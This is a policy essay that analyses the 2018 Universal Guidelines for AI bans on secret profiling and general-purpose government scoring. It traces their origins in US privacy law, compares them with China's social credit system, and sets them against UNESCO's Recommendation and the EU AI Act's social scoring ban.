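# The bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring in the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI

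## The two prohibitions of 2018: wording, origins and reasons

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence are a non-binding declaration of twelve principles for AI systems that affect people's rights. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018, at the yearly international conference of data protection commissioners, the officials who enforce privacy law. The coalition asked governments to write the principles into national law. Much of the work came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that has done research, lobbied and sued over privacy since 1994, and from its president at the time, the lawyer Marc Rotenberg, who helped draft the text. EPIC reported in its launch-day release, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018), that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations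 from 30 countries had endorsed the guidelines. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed them the same day.

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains twelve principles. Ten give rights to individuals or duties to institutions, such as a duty to check the quality of data, and the other two are flat prohibitions. The tenth principle reads: "No institution shall establish or maintain a secret profiling system." Under the eleventh, no national government may "establish or maintain a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents".

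Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A shop that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant is profiling her. The Universal Guidelines do not define the word. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank on data law, surveyed US state privacy statutes and found that most of those with rules on profiling share a definition, which covers predictions about a person's finances, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements (CIPL, 2024).

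A score summarises a profile as a number. A credit score, for example, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. A unitary score, the term in the heading of the eleventh principle, is a single score that a government gives each person and uses for many purposes. A universal identifier is also a single number for each person, but it only identifies people and does not rate them. Because the same number appears in every official record, officials can use it to link a person's tax, medical and school files.

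The ban on secret profiling applies to any "institution", which covers both public bodies and private companies, while the ban on unitary scoring applies only to national governments. Read literally, the scoring ban does not cover a score kept by a city or province. This matters for China's social credit system, which the Universal Guidelines do not name.

### Older rules on secret records and universal numbers

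The Public Voice attached a list of references to the Universal Guidelines. It includes the US Privacy Act of 1974, the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980, the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and the Madrid Privacy Declaration, a civil-society statement of 2009. A call for signatures from CSISAC, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on the digital economy, describes the Madrid declaration as the main reference document (*Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The drafters or their allies named these sources for the Universal Guidelines as a whole, and nobody tied any of them to the ban on secret profiling in particular.

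The list omits the closest forerunner of that ban, the 1973 report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The committee heard more than 100 witnesses on how computers were affecting record keeping and proposed a code of five principles. The first was that there must be no personal data systems "whose very existence is secret". The others gave people a way to see their records, correct them and stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and made record keepers answerable for reliability and misuse. The committee objected that record keeping had become one-sided, with people increasingly giving information to large, faceless organisations and sometimes not knowing that an organisation held a record on them.

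The HEW committee's rule clearly resembles the 2018 clause, though it is not documented that the clause derives from it. The two are also linked by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who sat on the committee and whose 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is on The Public Voice's list. The 2018 prohibition is stricter because it has no exceptions, whereas the committee accepted departures from its principles where a law specifically provided for them and the individual's own interest or a paramount interest of society required it.

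Congress took up the committee's approach in the Privacy Act of 1974, which obliges federal agencies to publish a notice of the existence and character of each "system of records" they keep. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183* lists preventing "the secret gathering of information" among the aims of the bill's sponsors. The Act fell well short of that aim. EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* points out that law-enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the Act's rules. It also describes a gap found by a commission that Congress created to review the subject. A database counted as a system of records only if officials looked people up in it by name, number or some other personal identifier, so some agencies escaped the Act by sorting their employees by rank. The commission added that the published notices did limited good, since few people read the government gazette that carried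 them.

The history of universal identifiers bears on the scoring clause. In a separate chapter, *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, HEW's 1973 committee set eight criteria for such an identifier. It had to be unique, permanent and issued to everyone, and it had to contain no information about its holder, because that information would spread automatically wherever people used the number. The committee recommended that the United States not adopt one in the foreseeable future. It worried about a number gradually spreading to new uses. The government had introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to keep accounts of workers' earnings. State unemployment offices adopted it from 1937, a presidential order of 1943 directed federal agencies to use it in any new numbering system for individuals, and the tax service adopted it in 1961. Each office had picked a number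 that already existed, without anyone deciding to create a national identifier.

Congress responded by limiting government demands for Social Security numbers without banning them. Section 7 of the Privacy Act, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Social Security Number Usage*, bars federal, state and local agencies from denying anyone a legal right or benefit for refusing to give the number. The Department of Justice describes wide exceptions. The rule does not apply where a federal statute requires the number, or to record systems that already relied on it under rules made before 1975. An agency that asks for the number must state its authority for asking and how it will use the number. Private firms could still ask for it. A spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security Number Isn't a Private Affair* that customers were free to withhold the number, though companies could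 then deny them service.

### EPIC's case about travellers

Four decades after the HEW report, EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about a system that closely matched the old worry. US Customs and Border Protection ran the program, called the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, which drew on personal information from government agencies, commercial data brokers and the internet. The agency used secret analytic tools to assign "risk assessments" to travellers, including US citizens flying within the country. EPIC (2015) titled its account of the case "Secret Government Profiling Program", which is close to the wording of the later prohibition.

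The complaint shows how the exemptions in the Privacy Act worked in practice. According to Courthouse News, EPIC objected that travellers never learned their own risk assessments, because the Department of Homeland Security had exempted the underlying Automated Targeting System from the Act's notification and access rules. In February 2016 a federal judge ruled for EPIC, finding, as EPIC (2016) reported, that it had "the more convincing argument". In March 2017, however, the court declined to order the release of certain further material, and EPIC appealed (EPIC, 2017).

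EPIC was also concerned about private scores. *Privacy Group Challenges Secret Tennis Scoring System* (Posses, 2017) reported that on 17 May 2017 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to look into a proprietary formula that rated tennis players, including children under 13. A year later, five months before the scoring clause appeared in draft, EPIC (2018) renewed the request and warned that such a rating might one day provide the basis for "social scoring" and "government rating of citizens".

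No document from the launch connects these cases to the two prohibitions. A year later, in a letter to Massachusetts legislators, EPIC (2019) mentioned both its lawsuit over travellers and the Universal Guidelines, but as part of a general call for transparency. The link is therefore an inference from shared authorship and nearly identical wording, and it is fairly safe for secret profiling but weaker for scoring.

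### From the draft to the final text

Both clauses were broader two weeks before the launch. A draft dated 9 October 2018, on which The Public Voice invited comments, banned any "secret profile on an individual". Its next clause, titled "Prohibition on National Scoring", forbade a national government to keep "a score on its citizens or residents", with no mention of a general purpose. The draft's data quality principle also limited secondary uses of data collected for AI processing to the original purpose of collection. The Michael Dukakis Institute printed the same wording in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) and told readers that the text was open for signature, so some early endorsers may have seen the stricter version.

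The first change allows a detective to keep secret notes on one suspect, such as the suspect's associates, habits and likely next move. Under the draft, those notes are a secret profile on an individual, so no police force could keep them. Under the final text, a single file is hardly a "profiling system", especially since The Public Voice assumed that anything within the scope of the Universal Guidelines involves some automated decision-making. Both versions would forbid the police from running hidden software that ranked every resident by likelihood of offending. The final version would also forbid setting up the software, before it had profiled anybody.

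A harder case lies between these, in which the public knows about the system but each person's profile stays hidden. The draft covered this case because it treated every hidden profile as a breach, but the final wording may not. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) openly described a border agency tool that compares information on travellers with law-enforcement and intelligence data using "risk-based scenarios and assessments". Anyone could learn that the system existed, but travellers could not learn their own assessments. If "secret" refers to the existence of a system, the final wording allows the practice that EPIC had spent years fighting.

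The second change would affect a tax office that gives every taxpayer a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of under-reported income and uses it only to choose whom to audit. The draft prohibited this as a score on citizens and residents, but the final text permits it because a score with one use is not general-purpose. The score could then spread from office to office, as the Social Security number did. If the immigration office, the student loan office and the agency that licenses taxi drivers all adopt it, at some point it becomes a unitary score, but the clause sets no threshold, and each office can truthfully say that it only used an existing number.

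The sentence on secondary use might have stopped that drift at the first request, but it was dropped from the draft. Its protection would have been imperfect, because it covered data "collected for AI processing", and a tax office collects returns to levy tax, whatever software it later runs on them. It was also unclear whether the sentence covered scores, which an office computes rather than collects. Even so, it was the closest the draft came to the HEW committee's principle that information given for one purpose should not be used for another without consent. With this sentence removed and the scoring clause narrowed at the same time, the final text forbids the finished unitary score but not the steps that lead to it.

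The published documents do not explain any of these changes, but other edits in the same revision may hint at the reasons. The revision changed a duty to avoid "bias" to a duty to avoid "unfair bias" and dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable. The Public Voice explained the bias edit by saying that all automated systems reflect some bias. Similar reasoning could lie behind the other changes, though this is a guess. Police forces keep confidential files and tax offices rank returns by risk, so few governments would probably have been willing to adopt a ban on either.

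### The reasons The Public Voice gave

The short explanatory memorandum that accompanied the Universal Guidelines is nearly the whole record of why the two prohibitions exist. Three days after the launch, EPIC urged the National Science Foundation, a US research funder, to adopt the principles. In its submission, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), EPIC argued at length from most of the other principles but only reprinted the two prohibitions.

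In two sentences of the memorandum, The Public Voice derived the ban on secret profiling from the third principle, the duty to make public which institution is responsible for an AI system. It was concerned about an imbalance in which the institution may have a great deal of information about a person who does not even know who runs the system. That person cannot ask for the reasons behind a decision or get a mistake corrected, because they do not know whom to contact. Outsiders such as courts and journalists do not know either, so the "independent accountability" that the drafters wanted becomes impossible. The drafters banned secret profiling outright because it is the extreme case of this imbalance.

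This derivation is slightly odd. An institution meets the third principle by announcing that it runs a profiling system. If that announcement also ends the secrecy, the tenth principle adds little to the third apart from its tone. It adds a separate requirement only if "secret" covers more than the operator's name, for example the data that go in or the profile that comes out. The memorandum does not explain the word.

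The case against unitary scores is longer and starts from universal identifiers. The Public Voice observed that data protection law disfavours these identifiers because they make it possible to profile a person across separate areas of life, and that legislators often regulate them and sometimes prohibit them. American law weakly supports the claim about regulation, but the memorandum contains no example of a prohibition. The Public Voice argued that a unitary score is worse than an identifier because it presupposes the combined profile that an identifier only makes possible, and adds "a predetermined outcome across multiple domains of human activity".

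The HEW committee's criteria support a stronger version of this comparison than The Public Voice made. The committee wanted an identifier to contain no information because anyone who received the number would also receive whatever information it contained. A score consists entirely of such information, so a clerk who receives one already has a view of the person, whereas a clerk who receives only an identifier must still open the file and form one.

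"Predetermined" is too strong if officials treat the number as one consideration among several, but the danger is real. Suppose that five offices each judge a person separately and each gets one person in twenty wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same person is one in 3.2 million. If all five rely on one score with the same error rate, that chance is one in twenty. Real offices share records and prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent, but separate judgements still give a person whom one office has misjudged some chance of a fair hearing at the next.

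The last step explains why the clause binds only governments. The Public Voice conceded that unitary scores might also emerge in the private sector, but wrote that those could "conceivably" face market competition and government regulation, while for government scores there is "not even the possibility of counterbalance".

The part of this claim about competition has earlier support. In 1973, HEW's committee found some evidence that competition restrains careless record keeping by businesses, especially those, like banks, that deal with the same customers continually. But a person with a grievance against a government office "usually has nowhere else to take his business" and may suffer a penalty for refusing to cooperate.

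The half that concerns regulation is much weaker, since law can bind governments as well as firms. Section 7 of the Privacy Act restricts government agencies but not private companies, and individuals can sue federal agencies under the same Act. Buttarelli, the most senior official to endorse the Universal Guidelines, headed an office that supervises how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. Voters can also remove a government that scores them. It would be more accurate to claim that governments can loosen the checks on themselves. The Department of Homeland Security exempted its own targeting system from the rules on notification, and EPIC's lawsuit produced some documents and then stalled. Elections protect a majority better than they protect the few people at the bottom of a scale. They offer no protection where they are not free, which matters for a declaration meant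 to apply everywhere.

Private scores can escape competition. A credit bureau's customers are lenders, and the people it scores do not choose it. If one bureau dominates, or if all of them use similar data, a borrower with a bad score can no more go elsewhere than a taxpayer can. The 1973 committee also saw little difference in the courts, judging government data systems "virtually immune" to suits by individuals and private ones "no less so". The state still differs in its power to compel and in how many areas of life it controls at once. Those differences are reason enough to treat a government's unitary score as the graver danger, but they do not show that private scores can safely be left to the market.

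In February 2020 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Airbnb, the home-rental company, secretly rated its customers' "trustworthiness". According to EPIC (2020), the rating drew on customers' social media posts and relationships, and changed with the scores of people they knew. EPIC cited the Universal Guidelines among the public policies that it said Airbnb had failed to follow. The scoring clause could not be used against a company, so EPIC's legal case relied on American consumer and credit-reporting law. The European Union's AI Act later extended a ban on social scoring to private bodies.

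## China's social credit system and the ban on a single national score

Many people read the ban on unitary scores as a response to China's social credit system, a set of state programmes that record whether companies, officials and individuals obey the law and penalise those that do not. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, wrote in his foreword to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), for example, that the Universal Guidelines deal with hard problems such as a Chinese system that scores each person on "their allegiance to the government".

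The clause does not mention China, and neither do the explanatory memorandum, the draft of 9 October 2018 or the account of the launch in EPIC's newsletter.

On 19 November 2018, less than a month after the guidelines were launched, Rotenberg (2018), in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, told an OECD meeting in Paris that the scoring ban was "perhaps the most important principle" of the twelve. As an example, he cited a Bloomberg column by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil about a "ubiquitous social credit score" that tracks how people behave on trains and whether they pay their bills. Two of the drafters, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021), again used China as their example in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, writing that its system turns real-time data, including biometrics, into a score that can determine a person's job, housing and transport.

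China was therefore the drafters' standard illustration almost from the start, but neither statement says that it prompted the clause. O'Neil's column appeared in November, after the text was final. Rotenberg was warning the OECD's members, most of them democracies, about their own future, because he thought it would be "too easy to adopt these systems". That fits the memorandum, which calls a unitary score a "risk". The drafters probably had China in mind, but no document proves it.

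### The 2014 plan and the court blacklist

The most detailed account of the system is *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which MERICS, a Berlin research institute, updated in May 2022. MERICS traces the system to the early 1990s, when China began to develop credit ratings so that banks could lend to farmers and small firms with no financial history. From 2011 officials also wanted the system to reduce food safety scandals, pollution, fraud and corruption, and in 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to build it by 2020. The Chinese words translated as "credit" range in meaning from the ability to repay a loan to honesty in general, and MERICS found no clear legal definition. It counted 47 institutions that helped shape the system.

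The system mainly targets companies, but it also covers individuals, social organisations and government bodies. Only Communist Party organisations are exempt. It works in roughly four steps. First, officials attach a file to a unique number, which for individuals is their existing identity number. Second, agencies add records of violations and penalties to the file. Third, courts and agencies place serious offenders on public blacklists and reward good conduct with "red lists". Fourth, other agencies impose their own restrictions on those blacklisted, following the leadership's principle that "once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". The identity number is a universal identifier, but none of the four steps requires a score.

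The courts' list of people who evade judgments affects individuals most. A person who could pay a debt or a court-ordered fine but refuses may end up on it, and then cannot travel by air or high-speed train, stay in four- or five-star hotels, or send children to expensive private schools. In 28 cities that MERICS studied, such defaulters made up 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings. Blacklists of all kinds in those cities held just over 700,000 people and companies, about 0.5 per cent of the combined population. MERICS cites a news report about a person in Wuhan whom the authorities barred from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, or about $85.

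### Points in the cities and at Alibaba

The popular picture of the system comes mostly from local experiments. MERICS counted 43 pilot cities that had started projects since 2014, and the government chose 28 model cities in 2018 and 2019. Some cities gave residents points. MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee writes in *China's social credit score* that Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for people who missed reservations or cheated in online games, but the plan came to nothing.

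Alibaba, the e-commerce company, ran a separate scheme called Sesame Credit. A high score brought benefits from Alibaba's other businesses and their partners. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, warned against confusing Sesame Credit with the government's pilots, and MERICS thinks this confusion did much to spread the belief in a single national score. The government at first expected the technology companies to take part in the official system but later excluded them because it feared side effects and a public backlash. The central bank also denied Alibaba a credit licence.

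The national government did consider scoring individuals. According to Brussee, the main blueprints did not mention it, but in late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". *China's Social Credit System* (Chorzempa, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) described the whole project as an attempt to extend financial credit scoring to other areas of government regulation. The fear of a national score was therefore reasonable when The Public Voice drafted its clause in October 2018, since Chinese cities had tried scoring their residents and the State Council had said it would explore the idea.

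In 2019 the central government declared that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. By then critics in the official media were objecting that scores illegally restricted people's rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. Wenzhou introduced a scheme in 2019 that only gave encouragement, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its score voluntary and limited it to rewards. Officials in Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and parking fees out of their scoring.

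MERICS compares the surviving city scoring schemes to airline loyalty programmes. Few people joined them. In Hangzhou, about 1.87 million people, or 15 per cent of residents, activated an account, compared with 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu. Each city used its own criteria, so a score earned in one city usually did not count in another.

### From the draft laws to late 2026

Since then the government has mostly tried to standardise the system. Officials drafted a national social credit law in 2020 and another in 2022, according to the Independent Media Institute (2025). Since 2021 a national agency has kept two catalogues, one of the data that may enter a public credit file and one of the rewards and punishments that may result. These limit what local officials can add on their own. In March 2025 the government issued new national guidelines calling for the full integration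 of social credit into economic and social life, which suggests that the system will expand but not necessarily that it will assign scores.

Companies were still prominent in the social credit system in 2026. China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) reported tax authority figures on firms' records in paying taxes and social security, and said that more firms were repairing bad records. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported on a study by a Chinese legal scholar, who argued that AI would make the system better at assessing citizens but could also turn it into large-scale surveillance. On 4 December, Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) criticised new rules on a national digital identity. The rules concern an identifier rather than a score, but the group expects them to erode what is left of online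 anonymity.

### Whether a national score exists

MERICS concluded that China had no unified score for individuals, that the original plan had not included one and that there would not be one. Brussee writes that "such a score simply does not exist." But *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) describes the 2014 plan as a project to rate every Chinese citizen on good behaviour, and the trade news site Biometric Update has written that the government scores each of its 1.4 billion citizens.

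MERICS has much stronger evidence. Its researchers built a database of 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, plus about 1,000 from cities. A score that decided who could rent a flat or board a train would have appeared in those documents, because local officials would have needed instructions for using it. MERICS is also not defending the system, which it accuses of enforcing repressive laws. Its claim about intentions is a little too simple, given what the State Council wrote in 2016, and its prediction could prove wrong, but its claim that no such score existed when it wrote is well supported.

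Companies do receive ratings. Brussee reports that the national market regulator planned to grade firms nationwide from A to D, and that firms in Zhejiang province could already look up an overall credit score. Regulators use these ratings to decide how closely to supervise a firm. The ratings may not be very informative, since Alibaba had the highest possible score in Zhejiang while the authorities were pursuing it for monopolistic behaviour.

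The system can do harm even without a personal score. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Some public schools refused places to children whose parents were on the debtors' list. Ningbo's rules allowed the environmental department to blacklist a firm for any violation the department "believes" should count. In a Chinese newspaper's survey, 83.9 per cent of respondents feared being on a blacklist without knowing it.

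Poor administration has limited the system's reach. For various sector blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of records reached the central databases, so restrictions did not apply "everywhere". This limit may not last, because the government regards the gaps as a fault and is trying to close them.

### The clause applied to each part

Taken literally, the ban on general-purpose scores permits nearly everything described above.

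The court blacklist is national and covers individuals, but it is a list rather than a graded score. It could be called a score with two values, listed and not listed, but the memorandum refers to a "multi-purpose number", and hardly anyone would describe a list of debtors that way. It is also unclear whether the blacklist is general-purpose. A single unpaid judgment puts a person on it, but the consequences extend to travel, hotels and schooling. Rongcheng's early score, by contrast, drew on many kinds of behaviour and had effects that largely stopped at the city limits. The clause does not specify whether the breadth of a score's data or of its uses makes it general-purpose. The memorandum's objection to "a predetermined outcome across multiple domains" suggests the uses, and on that test the blacklist is closer to what the drafters feared than any of the city scores.

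Rongcheng's score falls outside the ban for a different reason: a city kept it. Chinese cities set their own criteria, and the central government later reined them in, so it is a stretch to say that the national government "established" their scores, even though cities answer to it and it chose the model cities. The stricter draft of 9 October would not have covered Rongcheng's score either, because it too applied only to national governments.

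The ban doesn't cover Sesame Credit because it is private. Regulators did restrain it, as The Public Voice had thought they might. But MERICS notes that the government still benefits from such schemes, which accustom people to the idea that the trustworthy deserve better treatment. It also notes that technology companies have won contracts to build the official data platforms. The ban also doesn't cover the national grades for companies, because a company is not a citizen or resident in the ordinary sense and the grades serve one purpose.

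The clause can have perverse results. Suppose Beijing turned Hangzhou's scheme into a national one, still voluntary, with a single score that only earned people cheaper bus fares and library loans without a deposit. The clause would forbid this, because it has no exception for voluntary schemes or for rewards, but it would still allow the government to bar debtors from trains and planes.

### A missed target or a precaution

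If the drafters meant to describe China as it was in 2018, they got it wrong. They banned a single national score, but the Chinese state was linking records and punishments, which can do most of the same damage without a score.

The clause makes more sense as a precaution. The State Council had raised the idea of a personal score two years earlier, and a ban disrupts little when nobody has yet built what it forbids. China already has the identity numbers, the files and the agreements on joint punishment, so a national score would need little more than a formula and better data. But the clause does not restrict these existing measures, which are what have hurt people so far.

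According to Brussee, China's retreat from scoring also had little to do with outside pressure. The authorities had tried something like it and found it was not what they wanted. A score that covered everything a person did would be too opaque to be useful, and a state that wants to suppress dissidents has more efficient covert tools. Brussee thinks the foreign preoccupation with scores distracts from those tools. MERICS lists several, including the camera programme Sharp Eyes and the Integrated Joint-Operations Platform in Xinjiang, and says they often work covertly and beyond legal limits. The tenth clause, on secret profiling, fits them better than the ban on scoring does, though even that fit is uncertain because outsiders know these programmes by name.

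### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that rejects the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, did not name any country engaged in these practices. All 193 member states, including China, supported the draft. According to Biometric Update, China's support surprised AI ethicists around the world.

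Whether China's acceptance of the UNESCO Recommendation was surprising depends on what social scoring means. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, who had welcomed the proposal weeks earlier, used the term for China's system as a whole, and in that sense China had endorsed a ban on its own system. If social scoring instead means one AI-generated number that determines a person's place in society, China gave up nothing, because it had no such number. Germany and Italy had proposed the wording with China in mind, but China could accept it by maintaining that its own system was not social scoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022), from Rotenberg's new organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, listed the Recommendation among the year's achievements as having "banned social scoring". That overstates its force, since it does not bind the states that adopt it.

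China's acceptance is still poor evidence that its system doesn't involve the kind of scoring the sentence rejects. The same sentence also rejects mass surveillance, and China accepted it when MERICS was describing almost nationwide coverage by surveillance cameras. China might likewise have accepted the rejection of scoring regardless of what its own system did.

The 2021 Recommendation also covers only AI, and MERICS found that the social credit system ran largely on human reports, Excel worksheets and the messaging app WeChat. A clerk in Rongcheng who manually deducted points for littering would not have breached the Recommendation, but might have if they had used AI. If officials add AI to the credit files, as the scholar in IANS's report fears, it will be harder for them to argue that the Recommendation doesn't apply to them.

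## How the EU AI Act came to ban social scoring, and how its ban differs

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act bans a few practices and allows "high-risk" systems subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. It places few or no duties on most other systems. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which roughly means using AI to evaluate people's behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to certain kinds of bad treatment. The first version of this ban was much like the 2018 clause on general-purpose scores, but lawmakers removed most of the similarities over the next three years.

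### From the expert group of 2019 to the law of 2024

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. Genicot traces the AI Act's later ban on social scoring to a passage in these guidelines. The group accepted that institutions often score people within one area of life, as a school does with marks. But it warned against "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of a person's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in all aspects of life and on a large scale. The group thought such scoring would endanger democratic values, especially if the scorers had not defined its purpose and made it public.

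The Commission turned the warning into a ban in its proposal of April 2021. The ban covered AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, used to evaluate people's "trustworthiness" over time. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, described this as social scoring "for general purpose". The proposal, like the 2018 clause, was aimed at the state and at scores with many uses, but it applied only if the score led to bad treatment, a requirement that has survived almost unchanged.

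Two months later the EU's data protection authorities asked for a wider ban. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, quotes their warning that AI social scoring "can lead to discrimination and is against the EU fundamental values". They pointed out that private companies such as social media firms also hold enough data to score people. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed in November 2022 to extend the ban to private bodies, and the European Parliament did so in spring 2023. According to Genicot, this was the only major amendment, and lawmakers argued much less about scoring than about facial recognition in public places.

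The final text also dropped "trustworthiness" and "for general purpose". A common explanation for the first change is that "trustworthiness" was too vague, and too narrow to cover all the purposes for which people build scores. With both phrases gone, the ban is no longer limited to judgements of moral character and can also cover a score with a single use.

### China and the Universal Guidelines as influences

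There is good evidence that lawmakers had China in mind. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, gave social scoring as an example of a dangerous use of AI and said, "China uses it to control individuals." The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, cited Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban. The Act itself does not mention China, and Breton was speaking two years after the proposal, so his statement is better evidence of how the Commission presented the ban than of why officials drafted it. But the proposal's focus on public authorities and trustworthiness closely fits the popular picture of China's social credit system. That picture does not explain why both the Council and the Parliament had extended the ban to companies by the time Breton spoke.

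No known document shows that the Universal Guidelines influenced the AI Act's text. The 2021 recital and the 2018 clause share the words "general purpose" and a concern with governments, but people worried about China could easily have arrived at both independently. One possible channel of influence was Giovanni Buttarelli, who endorsed the Universal Guidelines at their launch and was European Data Protection Supervisor until his death in 2019. That office co-wrote the data protection authorities' 2021 opinion, but in it the authorities asked lawmakers to cover private scores, which pushed the Act away from the 2018 clause.

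### The conditions of the ban

On 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, it called them non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. FPF's guide covers the guidelines in detail. The social scoring ban, Article 5(1)(c), applies only if all of its conditions are met.

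The Act's ban applies only when someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, so it binds both the company that supplies the software and the office that runs it. Like UNESCO's Recommendation, it does not cover a clerk who adds up points by hand.

The ban applies only to AI systems that evaluate or classify people, individually or in groups. Their output can be a number, a ranking or a label such as "high fraud risk". The ban does not cover ratings of companies, so it would not prohibit China's grades for firms.

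The ban covers only AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", which excludes a single rating based on data from one isolated context. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an asylum authority that monitors a refugee camp with cameras and motion sensors and uses weeks of behaviour to estimate who might run away. This would meet the time condition, though not necessarily the others.

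The evaluation must draw on social behaviour or on personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. Both terms are very broad. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and dealing with public offices, and personal characteristics include income, ethnicity, profession and location. Genicot cites a 2013 study that used people's Facebook likes to predict their personality, intelligence and sexual orientation. A lender could therefore score applicants on their personality without ever asking them about it.

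The ban applies only if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment". Detrimental treatment involves some harm, while unfavourable treatment only means that a person fares worse than others. The score need not be the sole cause, so an agency cannot avoid the ban by having an official sign off on decisions that depend heavily on the AI's output. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it.

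Finally, the treatment must have one of two faults. It may occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it may be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The guidelines give several examples of data from unrelated contexts:

- a tax authority that picks people for inspection partly by their social habits and internet connections
- a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from social media activity
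- a job centre that scores unemployed people on their health or marital status, when these have nothing to do with the purpose of the score

As an example of disproportionate treatment, the guidelines describe a government that rates citizens on their social life, online activity, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, and restricts services for those with low scores. This is close to what many people imagine China does.

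The 2018 clause permits a tax office to score taxpayers using any data, as long as it uses the score only to choose whom to audit. However, other principles in the Universal Guidelines require institutions to check the quality and relevance of their data and to avoid unfair bias. Under the Act's ban, whether the score is legal depends on the data and on what happens to the taxpayer.

The Commission's guidelines also allow much ordinary scoring. Banks may score borrowers on relevant financial data, and agencies may look for fraud, if they have a defined purpose, obey other laws and treat people proportionately. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes the exemption for "legitimate scoring practices in line with Union and national law". It also reports an example of unacceptable scoring, in which a private insurer uses people's spending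 and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance. Insurers may still score risk, so the problem must be the data this insurer chose to use.

### The two bans compared

| | Universal Guidelines, eleventh principle | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | National governments | Public and private bodies that supply or use the system |
| Kind of score | A general-purpose score on citizens or residents | A score, ranking or label built over time from social behaviour or personal characteristics |
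| Whether AI is necessary | The clause does not mention AI, though The Public Voice assumed some automated decision-making | Yes |
| Whether bad treatment must follow | No | Yes, though a system intended or able to cause it is enough |
| Exceptions | None | None in the article itself. The Act exempts purely military, defence and national security uses, and a recital protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
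| Penalties | None, because the declaration is non-binding | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The 2018 clause bans the score itself, while the Act bans certain effects of a score. The Commission guidelines narrow this gap a little in practice, because they also count effects that are only planned. If a government built an AI system to rate its citizens and planned to deny services to those with the lowest scores, it would break the Act before it turned anyone away. But a government could lawfully compile and keep the same scores for research, provided the system was neither intended nor able to affect how anyone was treated. The 2018 drafters would have objected, because another government could later use the scores.

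The fines, which FPF sets out in the first part of its series, are a serious threat to companies. Each member state decides how far they apply to its own public authorities, so the bodies that most worried The Public Voice may face no fine.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids state and local government bodies from using AI to give people a social score that results or may result in bad treatment. It describes that treatment in nearly the same words as the EU's Act, and adds the infringement of any constitutional or legal right. The two laws share whole phrases, so the Texan legislators very probably borrowed the wording, whereas the Universal Guidelines and the EU's 2021 proposal share only a couple of words. The Texas law lets companies score people, as the 2018 clause does. It also covers cities, which the clause leaves out,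 but a state law cannot stop the federal government from keeping a score.

### Three cases under both rules

The 2018 clause would forbid a national government from scoring all its residents on volunteering, prompt tax payment and safe driving, and giving high scorers cheaper bus fares. It would also forbid a national version of Hangzhou's scheme.

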